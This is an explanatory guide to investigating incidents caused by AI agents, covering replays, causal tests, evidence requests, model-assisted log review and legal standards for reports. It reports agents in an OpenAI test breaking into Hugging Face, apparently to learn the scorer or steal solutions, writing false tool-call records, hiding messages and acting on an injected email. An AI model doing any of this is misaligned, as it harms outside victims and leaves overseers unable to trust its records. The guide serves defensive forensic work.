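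Tian and Pearl designed their method for models in which chance comes from unknown background conditions. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) considers systems that stay random even when every cause is known. If the replay captures every cause and only this randomness remains, the probability of necessity is 1 − p0, or about 0.86 using the same upper limit for p0. Tian and Pearl's minimum is still valid in such systems, so 0.80 is the safer figure to report.

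Even a minimum of 0.80 is too high, because it assumes that the true rate is exactly 14 in 20. The one-sided 95% lower limit for p1 is about 0.49. Combining it with the upper limit for p0 reduces the minimum to about 0.72, and we can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. Raising this joint confidence to 95% lowers the minimum to about 0.63. All three figures are above one half, the threshold Tian and Pearl use for the legal standard "more probable than not".

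These figures concern the email's role in the disclosure, not the agent's. With the rule in place and a deadline of noon, the disclosure almost certainly would not have required the agent, no matter how often the email persuaded the agent to send the thread.

Providers update and withdraw models, which can undermine the test because a newer version may ignore an email that misled the older one. Shah's program therefore treats a change of model as a separate intervention. If the original version is no longer available, a replay on a newer one is only weak evidence about the original. The investigator should record the version that the provider reports for each run.

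### A removal experiment that settled nothing

A replay can also fail to reproduce the action. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a simulated bank where an attacker could add text to documents and transaction descriptions. They planned to remove a suspected source and see whether the unauthorised action still occurred, but only one case was eligible.

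They ran that case twice unchanged and twice with the source removed. The incident did not recur in either condition, so they reported that they could not identify the effect of removing the source. With only two runs per condition, the true rate in either could have been as high as 78%. A follow-up of 48 runs did not identify the effect either, as 26 showed no incident and 22 were unresolved.

The incident didn't recur with the source or in the two runs without it, so these runs don't show whether the source had any effect. An investigator can avoid wasted work by running the unchanged version first. If the agent rarely repeats the action, the team should check for missing inputs or a changed model before it removes anything.

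A successful replay wouldn't prove the explanation either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that counterfactual reasoning tests an attribution without proving it, and that the world may change between attempts. The team should keep any evidence against the explanation alongside the replay results.

### Classifying who directed the act

Whether the agent was a required step is a separate question from who directed it. A user can order a disclosure that could not have happened without the agent, and an agent can act without orders in an incident where the harm would have happened anyway.

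Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into four categories. An action is "directly instructed" if the user asked for it, "interpretively derived" if the agent inferred it from an unclear request, and "autonomously initiated" if the agent began it unprompted. If the evidence doesn't settle which applies, the action is "indeterminate". The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA calls an action uninstructed only if neither the agent's operator nor any adversarial source directed it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection and the actions of a model that someone has intentionally backdoored, meaning altered so that it misbehaves under certain conditions.

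| What happened | Gruber and Hilgert's scale | US guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked the agent to send the thread to that address | Directly instructed | Instructed |
| The user wrote "sort out the payment query", and the agent sent the thread | Interpretively derived | Unclear |
| The outside email told the agent to send the thread | No close match | Instructed |
| Nothing in the agent's input or training directed it to send the thread | Autonomously initiated | Uninstructed |
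| Too little of the agent's input survives | Indeterminate | No category |

Gruber and Hilgert's scale and the agencies' approach differ most clearly on the outside email. The scale is based on the user's instructions, so an investigator might classify the act as autonomous because the user asked only for a summary. The agencies would call the same act instructed because an attacker directed it. If the investigator writes only that "the agent acted autonomously", readers could look for a fault in the model when the cause was an attacker's email. The simplest solution is to add a category for acts directed by a third party and name the source.

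Scheduled jobs can cause a similar disagreement. Gruber and Hilgert treat scheduled actions with no preceding user message as a sign of autonomy. But if the operator wrote a job that specifies the action, the action counts as instructed under the guidance. The guidance also refers to the operator, who may not be the user. An employee could tell an agent to do something that the company running it has forbidden, and the definition doesn't specify whose direction counts.

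Showing that an act was uninstructed is harder than showing that it was instructed. One email may be enough to show that someone directed the agent, but to call the act uninstructed, an investigator has to account for everything in the agent's input and consider whether the model has a backdoor. A backdoored model might send the thread in every replay, whichever email or note the investigator removed, and so appear to be acting on its own.

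### A decision procedure

The following steps allow a separate answer for each part of the question, including "undetermined".

1. Write down the harm and the time by which it has to occur. If people disagree about the description, test each version.
2. Match the agent's tool call to the service's own record. If the records can't distinguish the agent from someone using a stolen token, its part in the act is undetermined, and the remaining steps can't be completed.
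3. List every other route that could have caused the harm in time. If one of them would have done so independently of the agent, the agent wasn't required. The report should still state that the agent caused the harm if its action was the one that brought it about.
4. If no other route would have worked, the agent was a required step. If the records that would reveal another route are missing, whether it was required is undetermined.
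5. Replay the agent with and without the suspected email or note, and give the number of runs, the recurrences in each group and the model version. If the unchanged version rarely repeats the action, or the limits on the two rates overlap, the effect of that email or note is undetermined.
6. Classify who directed the act under both schemes, using the user's messages, scheduled jobs, stored notes and emails as well as the replay. If a gap in the agent's input could have contained an instruction that would change the classification, the direction is undetermined.

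## Investigating an agent that someone else runs

An investigator shows that an agent performed an act by matching its tool call to a service's own log. A company attacked by somebody else's agent usually has only its own logs, which show connections, sign-ins and changes to its systems. The agent's operator, meaning the person or organisation running it, has the transcripts, and the model provider may have another copy. The victim may not know at first who the operator or the provider is.

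Occasionally the transcripts end up on a victim's machine. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a server that an intruder had taken over to attack other companies. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex on it, so the server held full session logs, with the intruder's prompts, the tools used and the model's reasoning. The owner downloaded the intruder's working folder before cleaning the machine. Cleaning it first would probably have destroyed the best evidence of what happened to the other companies.

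### Outside signs of an agent

Without transcripts, investigators have to look for signs of an agent in their own logs. Speed, the most obvious sign, is weak evidence. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, an average of fewer than three a minute. A simple scanning script can send hundreds of requests a second, and a few people working in shifts could manage three commands a minute.

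An intruder's reactions to surprises are more informative. Suppose a server returns an unusual error and, four seconds later, the intruder sends a new command that corrects that problem. A fixed script couldn't do this unless its author had expected the error, and a person working alone would probably need longer. A skilled team with prepared tools might still manage it.

Many parallel sessions that try different things and use what was found in other sessions suggest a group of agents, but people who share notes can produce the same pattern. If many sessions suddenly stop together, an automated job might have reached its limit, or the intruder's server might have failed.

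Language models also make characteristic mistakes, such as trying a password that never existed or carrying on as though a failed command had worked. These mistakes don't prove that a model was involved, because scripts also guess passwords and people also misread results.

Text that looks generated, such as neat explanatory comments in a malicious script, shows at most that a model wrote it. A person could have asked a chatbot for the script and run it by hand. Agents also don't always write like chatbots. Many of the messages OpenAI's agents left for one another were long strings of capitals and underscores.

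The security company Elastic matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules it already had. Such rules can detect an intrusion without showing whether a person, a script or an agent carried it out. An investigator who has only these detections should report that the activity is consistent with an agent and list the other explanations.

### What Hugging Face could establish alone

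Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. By the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face had worked out how the intruder got in, which credentials it had reached and how it had moved between systems, and had checked that its own published software was clean. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, apparently using a harness built for security research. It didn't know which model was involved and did not name an operator.

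Hugging Face had unusually good evidence for a victim because it retrieved some of the agents' own logs while stopping the intrusion. The logs came from a code-testing sandbox, an isolated computer rented by another company, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of the fuller timeline that Hugging Face published later in July. By matching the sandbox logs to its own, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

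The agents had encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets that the team found after reproducing the encryption key. If the team had stopped at the simple search, it could have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

Hugging Face had too many logs to read by hand, so it used language models to analyze them. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator examining attack commands from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. It says the analysis took hours instead of days and didn't require sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. A firm that expects to need such a model should test one before an incident.

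### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. On 20 July, while investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had seen the same account in its own investigation, along with the network name of an OpenAI server.

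Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone. The credentials, the account and the server name appeared in both companies' records, so the match didn't depend on the pace or style of the attack.

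OpenAI's records then supplied details that Hugging Face couldn't have found. They identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of the work. They showed that an agent had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and shared them with other agents. They also showed that agents had been leaving one another messages on OpenAI's systems since May, and that a monitoring tool had raised an alert about a related test run on 27 June. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

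### Counting the agents and their actions

OpenAI also gave two METR staff members and one Redwood Research staff member access to its data for six days. Their report and OpenAI's both came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The three investigations measured different things.

| Investigation | What it counted | Figure |
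|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Actions it could recover | About 17,600 |
| METR and Redwood Research | Agents that used the main message board | Roughly 1,200 |
| METR and Redwood Research | Agents that took part in the attack | Roughly 700 |
| METR and Redwood Research | Messages and files on the board | More than 70,000 |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face production workers that ran the agents' code | 41 |
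| OpenAI | Private code repositories downloaded | 4 |

Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", as though there had been only one. From outside, the company had no reliable way to tell whether there was one agent or several hundred. The 17,600 actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which is very few for agents whose transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Most of their work must have happened where Hugging Face had no records.

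*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) bases its figures on about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI supplied in two overlapping sets. OpenAI selected the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board's address.

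To check coverage, the investigators sampled 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but they had records of only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had small gaps.

The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. They also caught ordinary mistakes, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data. The figure of 700 is therefore a good estimate of scale, not an exact count.

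### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ most on whether the agents' records were reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, Wijk and colleagues found false tool-call records that showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors saw.

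Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read different logs from the ones the investigators received. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the difference. Without an explanation, it is safest to check important entries in an operator's transcripts against the victim's logs.

The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. In the timeline summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. This fits the fact that they accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many had decided that their tasks were impossible. The agents' messages and reasoning support this explanation better than a list of stolen files could, though written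 reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what caused an action.

Hugging Face and OpenAI also have a smaller disagreement about timing. The first action Hugging Face recovered was at 02:28 on 9 July, and noze reports that Hugging Face's timeline has the agents running commands with full control of the sandbox from 04:01. OpenAI's table puts the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox, so it may have found activity that OpenAI hadn't traced. An operator's records can be incomplete even when the operator cooperates.

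METR and Redwood Research's investigation was also not fully independent. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so the investigators couldn't rule out earlier edits. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of incidents like this one.

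### Anthropic's estimate of an AI's share of the work

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic investigated as the model's provider, so it could examine the requests sent to the model and the replies. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

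Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the work, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. It didn't publish the counts behind the percentage or define a unit of work, and the percentage depends on the unit. If an agent sends 900 commands and a person makes six decisions, the agent has done over 99% of the work by number of actions, even though the person may have chosen every target and approved every theft.

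Anthropic also had to correct the speed in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake didn't disprove the estimate, but the pace was part of the evidence for it.

Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out network addresses, file hashes and other details that companies could look for in their own logs. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations, which could check the parts of the report about them, but outsiders could not test the 80% to 90% figure. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the operator each published a detailed account, so readers could find where the two disagreed.

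### What to request, and how quickly

A victim should send a preservation request on the day it identifies a possible operator, model provider or hosting company. The request asks the recipient to stop deleting relevant records, and the victim can ask for copies later. A provider may delete stored text within 30 days, but clean-up after an attack can destroy evidence much sooner. Soon after its alert on 19 July, OpenAI began rebuilding affected systems, and on 20 July it disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI preserved some evidence, but other operators may not.

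The request should give exact times in UTC, network addresses, account names and file hashes. For stolen credentials, the victim can send a hash or an identifier instead of the secret. The recipient needs enough detail to search, even if the victim isn't yet sure that an agent was involved.

| Who holds the records | What to request | What the records can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Complete transcripts, task instructions, scheduled jobs, agents' shared files and the harness's runtime logs | Which agents acted, and who or what directed them |
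| Model provider | Account details, model version, request times, stored inputs and outputs, and any misuse alerts | Who used the model, and whether the operator's transcripts are complete |
| Hosting company | Customer details, connection logs and a snapshot of the machine | Who controlled the address that the victim saw |
| File-sharing and similar services | Uploaded files, account details and access logs | Where stolen data went, and which agents or people collected it |

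The victim should also ask how the operator selected the transcripts. The METR and Redwood Research investigation began with fewer than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually used, and someone who received only the first set might have badly underestimated the number of agents.

A victim can test whether an operator's disclosure is complete by choosing 100 random events from its own log, without telling the operator in advance which ones, and asking for the tool call behind each. If the operator finds all 100, the victim can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of such events are missing from the operator's records. This tests only activity that the victim logged, so it can't reveal missing records of the agent's planning.

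The operator may take days to reply, but other deadlines still apply. Under EU data protection law, for example, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a personal data breach. Its first report may have to list the operator and model as unknown, as Hugging Face's did.

### Legal authority

Anyone can send a preservation request, but one from a private company doesn't by itself legally oblige the recipient to comply. An operator that should expect a lawsuit in the US generally has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and a federal court can penalise it for losing electronic records. A hosting company that nobody plans to sue may have no such duty.

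Police and prosecutors have stronger powers, which is a good reason to report the incident early. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a covered provider to preserve existing records for 90 days and renew the request for another 90. The agency then needs a warrant or other legal process to obtain them. In the EU, rules that took effect in August 2026 let authorities in criminal cases order covered providers in other member states to produce data, normally within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

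In a civil case, the victim can use a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. If the victim doesn't know who the operator is, a US court may let it sue an unnamed defendant and seek the name from a provider. Courts in England can order a third party that was innocently involved in wrongdoing to identify the person responsible.

The Stored Communications Act generally prevents a covered provider from giving a customer's messages to a private litigant without consent. How far this protects conversations with AI models is unsettled. The restriction matters less when a company runs its own model, as OpenAI did, because the transcripts are its own records. The quickest way to get evidence may be through a contract, if the victim is already a customer of the operator or provider and its agreement includes access to logs or help with investigations.

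A lawsuit also needs a legal claim, which is harder to make when nobody told the agent to attack. Schneier asked why the US government hadn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about whether to use that law, consumer protection rules or new legislation, and that existing law may give no clear answer. If a court dismisses the claim early, the victim may never receive the transcripts.

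Victims should be careful about collecting the evidence themselves, because accessing a third party's computer without permission can be a crime, even if an intruder has used it as a base. It is safer to ask the owner or hosting company for a copy of the evidence.

### The dispute over victims' access

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA mentions victims in Practice 8, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", which comes before notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Parnes (2026) nevertheless argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

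The criticism is fair about access to evidence. The practices are voluntary, so they give a victim no right to transcripts and no deadline it can enforce. They are aimed mainly at developers and especially, gHale notes, at those working with unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a control incident by whether an agent broke its operator's policies or security measures, not by whether it harmed an outside company.

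OpenAI leaves similar room for judgement in its own plan, where it promises to define who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate". An operator that notifies victims promptly can help them a great deal, but it still decides what to share, and the victims may want to sue it.

*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December CISA described intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, and advised the organisations under attack to adopt tighter access controls and advance authorization. Advance authorization presumably means approving emergency measures before an attack so that responders don't have to wait for permission.

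Faster containment would limit the harm, but victims could lose evidence if responders wipe a machine that an agent has used. The same advance approval should therefore let responders take a snapshot, export the logs and send preservation requests without waiting for a manager or lawyer.

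## Checking and reporting the findings

When there are too many records to read by hand, investigators may use language models to help, as Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research did. A model can produce a finding that happens to be true but isn't supported by the evidence the model received. Investigators can't rely on such a finding, because nobody can check it and the next one produced the same way may be false.

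### A transfer, a bill and "in-3"

Yun and colleagues studied this problem using saved runs of agents in a simulated bank, the same runs that led to their inconclusive removal experiment. They had told the agents to write a short account before each tool call and to list the inputs behind the action, using labels such as "in-3". An investigator can use such a label only if it has a binding, which is a preserved link to the record it refers to.

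In one case, an agent opened a bill that contained the recipient's account number, then transferred money to that account. It gave "in-3" as its basis. The researchers prepared two versions of the evidence. Both contained the tool log and the agent's account, but only one had a table of bindings, which linked in-3 to the bill. Neither contained the user's request. An investigator could ask three questions about the account number:

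- **Was it in the user's request?** Neither version can settle this, because the request is missing.
- **Which earlier records contain it?** Both versions show that the bill does. The transfer's own result repeats the number, but it came too late to be a source.
- **Which of those records did the agent cite?** Only the version with the table can settle this.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of two models that read the evidence, gave "the bill" as its answer to the last question, both with and without the table. The table made this a supported finding rather than a sensible guess. The bill was the only earlier record with the number, but without the table, in-3 could have been the user's request.

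Even then, the finding shows only which record the agent cited. It doesn't show that the bill led the agent to choose that recipient.

### Results from 64 cases

Yun and colleagues selected 96 runs and used a fixed rule to pick one action and one value, such as an account number, from each. The rule worked for 64 of the runs, which covered 13 banking tasks. Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Luna read all 64 cases with and without the bindings.

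In 28 cases, a reader needed the bindings to work out which record the agent had cited. In the other 36, the answer was clear without them, for example because the agent hadn't listed any inputs. The table shows the results for those 28 cases.

| Reader | Bindings | Supported answers | Correctly left undecided | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Withheld | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
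| Sonnet | Supplied | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | Withheld | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Supplied | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Luna also gave two answers with the bindings that were wrong in other ways.

Even without the bindings, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases, so it wasn't misreading the logs. Its guesses about citations were usually right because the agent had cited a record containing the value in 24 of the 28 cases. In the other four it hadn't, and an investigator can't tell from the incomplete evidence which kind of case they have. Suppose an agent sends a file to an address that appears in both an outside email and the user's contacts, and cites in-3. A reader who guesses that in-3 is the email may name the wrong source.

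Counting only true answers would have missed most of this improvement. Across all 64 cases, the bindings raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record from 46 to 49. The number that the supplied evidence justified, including correct decisions to leave a question open, rose from 26 to 49.

Adding the agent's own account led the readers to make unsupported claims about what the agent had cited. With only the tool log, Luna and Sonnet both correctly declined to say what it had cited in all 64 cases. With the account added without bindings, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet made 28. The account also didn't help them find the value in earlier records. Luna's correct answers fell from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, though differences this small could be chance.

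The researchers also tried replacing labels like "in-3" with random ones, which might have discouraged guessing. In the 28 cases, Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26. Supplying the bindings helped more, although each reader still got 15 of the 64 citation questions wrong when given the bindings and the original labels. The most common mistakes with bindings were adding a record that didn't belong and declining to answer when the evidence was sufficient.

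### Why a second reader isn't enough

Luna and Sonnet gave the same true but unsupported answer in 11 cases without the bindings and in none with them. Two readers who receive the same incomplete evidence can easily make the same guess, so their agreement doesn't make up for the missing record. Related models may also share habits, and in 17 of the cases Sonnet was reading the work of an agent from its own model family.

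A second reader can still catch mistakes. Luna made claims about the contents of the user's request in nine cases, even though the request was missing, and Sonnet made none. But when two readers disagree, someone has to check the records to see which one is right, and it is better to check them when the readers agree too.

For questions this simple, a short program did better than either model. It searched the earlier records for the value, used a table to match the labels the agent cited to records, and kept the records that appeared in both lists. It left the question open if the answer depended on a table it didn't have. It made no errors in any version of the 64 cases.

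That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers used the same matching rules to define the correct answers. Still, the result shows that these questions didn't need a language model. The program looks only for exact matches, so it would miss an account number typed with spaces, and it can't judge whether a sentence in an email amounts to an instruction.

The study covers one simulated bank and two models, and each model answered each version of a case only once. Newer models may be better at leaving questions open. No human investigators took part, so the study can't show whether people would guess as often, or how much bindings would help them in real cases. It also can't show how often real evidence lacks bindings, because the researchers removed them themselves.

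### Turning a model's draft into a checked finding

The first step is to keep each identifier linked to its record whenever someone copies or shortens the evidence. A label like "in-3" may refer to one email in one session and a different email in the next, so the export needs both the session's ID and the table that links labels to records. A PDF of the conversation, or a spreadsheet with only the "interesting" columns, can easily omit both. If the harness never recorded which record a label referred to, the investigator has to leave the citation undetermined, however obvious the answer seems.

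A binding doesn't replace the record it points to. If the table links in-1 to the user's request but the request is missing, the investigator knows what in-1 refers to but not what the user asked for.

The next step is to make the model's findings checkable. For each one, the model should give the action in question, the identifiers of the records it relies on and a status such as "supported" or "undetermined". A script can then check that:

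- each record exists in the evidence;
- each quoted value or sentence appears in the record;
- each claimed source came before the action;
- each label has a binding;
- matching identifiers, such as Message-IDs, really are identical.

A person should check what remains, such as whether an email's wording is an instruction. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026), who ran a working session on AI at a digital forensics conference, think examiners can't delegate their responsibility to evaluate and validate results. They suggest AI is useful for finding leads, sorting documents and email, and helping with code.

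It's also worth testing the model before relying on it, using questions with known answers. The team can remove the evidence for several of them. If the model answers those anyway, it will probably also answer when evidence from the incident is missing. The model should have no tools that can send or change anything, because instructions hidden in the evidence could affect it too.

The last step is to record which version of the evidence supports each finding. In the bill case, Sonnet's answer stayed the same, but the evidence supported it only once the table arrived. Investigations often receive new evidence late, for example when an operator sends missing transcripts a month later. If the team numbers each set of evidence and lists its files and their hashes, it can recheck earlier findings against the new set. Without that record, a later reader can't tell whether the team had the evidence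 when it reached its conclusion or guessed correctly.

### Wording the report

A report has to keep four kinds of statement apart, because readers will give them different weight.

When the report describes what a record contains, it should name the record and stay close to its contents, as in "The mail log contains a message to this address at 09:14:32." When investigators infer something from several records, the report should identify the conclusion as theirs, list the records they based it on and mention any serious alternative.

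The report needs to present anything the agent wrote about itself as the agent's own text. For example, "The agent wrote that the sender was the accountant" is accurate, but "The agent believed the sender was the accountant" treats generated text as a fact about the agent's state, which is hard to defend given the limits of reasoning traces.

When a question remains unanswered, the report should identify the missing evidence and what might settle the question. An unanswered question is different from a search that found nothing. For example, investigators can report that a message has no entry in the approval log if the log covers the whole period, but they can't determine whether anyone approved the message if the log no longer exists.

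Take the constructed case in which an agent read an outside email and sent a payment thread to an outside address. Suppose the replay gave the results used earlier, the team found no forwarding rule or other route, and the agent's stored reasoning described the sender as the company's accountant. A finding could read:

> At 09:14:32 on 12 May, the mail service sent the payment thread from the user's account to an outside address (record M7). The result of the agent's send call contains the same message ID (T31), so the agent requested this message. The user had asked only for a summary of the inbox (T27), but at 09:14:20 the agent had read an outside email containing that address (T29, M2). The investigators infer that this email led the agent to send the thread, because the address appears nowhere else in the agent's input and because, in replays, the agent sent the thread in 14 of 20 runs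 with the email and in none of 20 with a harmless substitute. They found no other route by which the thread would have reached the address by noon (searches S1 to S4), and they infer that it would not have done so without the agent. The agent wrote that the sender was the company's accountant (T30), but no other record supports this. The investigators have not determined who controls the address. These findings use evidence set 2. All times are mail-server times, and times from the agent's log have been corrected by 40 seconds to match.

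The codes in brackets refer to a numbered list of records and searches at the back of the report. Here is a version of the same finding that would cause trouble:

At 09:13:51, a phishing email tricked the AI into leaking the payment thread to an attacker. The AI said it had believed the sender was the company's accountant. Two AI models reviewed the logs and confirmed that the email was the cause. The user never approved the message, and nothing else could have leaked the thread.

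Much of this may be true, but a lawyer for almost anyone involved could pick it apart.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "At 09:13:51" | This time comes from the agent's slow clock. The thread left at 09:14:32 on the mail server's clock. |
| "tricked the AI into leaking" | The email's effect is an inference, and the paragraph gives neither the records nor the replay results behind it. |
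| "an attacker" | Nobody has established who wrote the email or who controls the address. |
| "admitted", "believed" | These words treat text that a model generated as a confession. |
| "Two AI models … confirmed" | Both models could have made the same guess from the same records. |
| "never approved" | Even a complete approval log with no entry shows only that the harness recorded no approval. |
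| "nothing else could have leaked the thread" | The team can report only the routes it looked for and the records it searched. |

The flawed version also doesn't give record numbers or identify the set of evidence, so a reader who doubts a sentence can't look up its source.

### What courts and standards bodies currently require

US federal courts don't yet have an evidence rule specifically for AI. If an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702, the existing rule on expert testimony, applies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, is worried about AI output that reaches court without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a program but doesn't know how it works.

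The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The revised draft would hold such output to the same standards as expert testimony, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. It covers only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. It would probably cover a model's written conclusion that an email caused the leak, but not a harness's record of a send call.

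A note to the draft lists what judges would usually consider, including what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances. An investigator who has kept a record of the model's version, its input and the results of the team's checks would be well placed to answer these questions.

The draft may never become a rule. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek another round of public comment yet. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study in June. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

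Courts also distinguish an authentic record from a reliable one. Under Rule 902(13), a certificate can authenticate a computer's output, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules notes that this doesn't ensure the output is reliable. A certificate could therefore help get an agent's transcript admitted as evidence without showing that the events in it happened as recorded.

An agent's written statements about itself are a harder problem. The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person said out of court, partly because nobody can cross-examine that person. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, since cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, according to Legal Theory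 Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). For example, he says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The extension wouldn't exclude every AI statement, because courts could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which ones to admit.

Prosecutors are also starting to ask about agents' records. On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", its term for advanced AI. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) reports that one question in the memorandum is whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions and decisions and of what the AI did. The memorandum creates no new legal duties, but a company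 under investigation would have a practical reason to be able to answer that question.

On the same day, New York's financial regulator published questions about how firms document an agent's reasoning and a customer's authorization. It also warned that firms may not always be able to verify whether a user or an agent took an action. It is collecting answers until 16 February 2027 and hasn't yet set a standard.

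The Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice covers digital forensics for criminal cases in England and Wales, and its second version took effect in October 2025. According to OFSR's *Digital Forensics Specialist Group Minutes 2 February 2026* (2026), the regulator's advisers agreed that police need clear processes for assessing AI review tools before adopting them. The minutes also record that the existing guidance on validating digital methods no longer fully matches the code.

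The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body whose documents many laboratories follow, had no published standard on using generative AI in examinations as of summer 2026. The closest title on its list is a 2021 overview of AI in video analysis. SWGDE's general documents on testing forensic tools and writing reports are still a reasonable starting point.

The Academy of Experts, a professional body, has published guidance for expert witnesses on using AI in their work. Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* (2026) lists invented content, bias and the difficulty of validating results among the risks. An investigator who may have to testify should therefore disclose which model the team used in the analysis, what data and prompts they gave it, and how they checked its answers.
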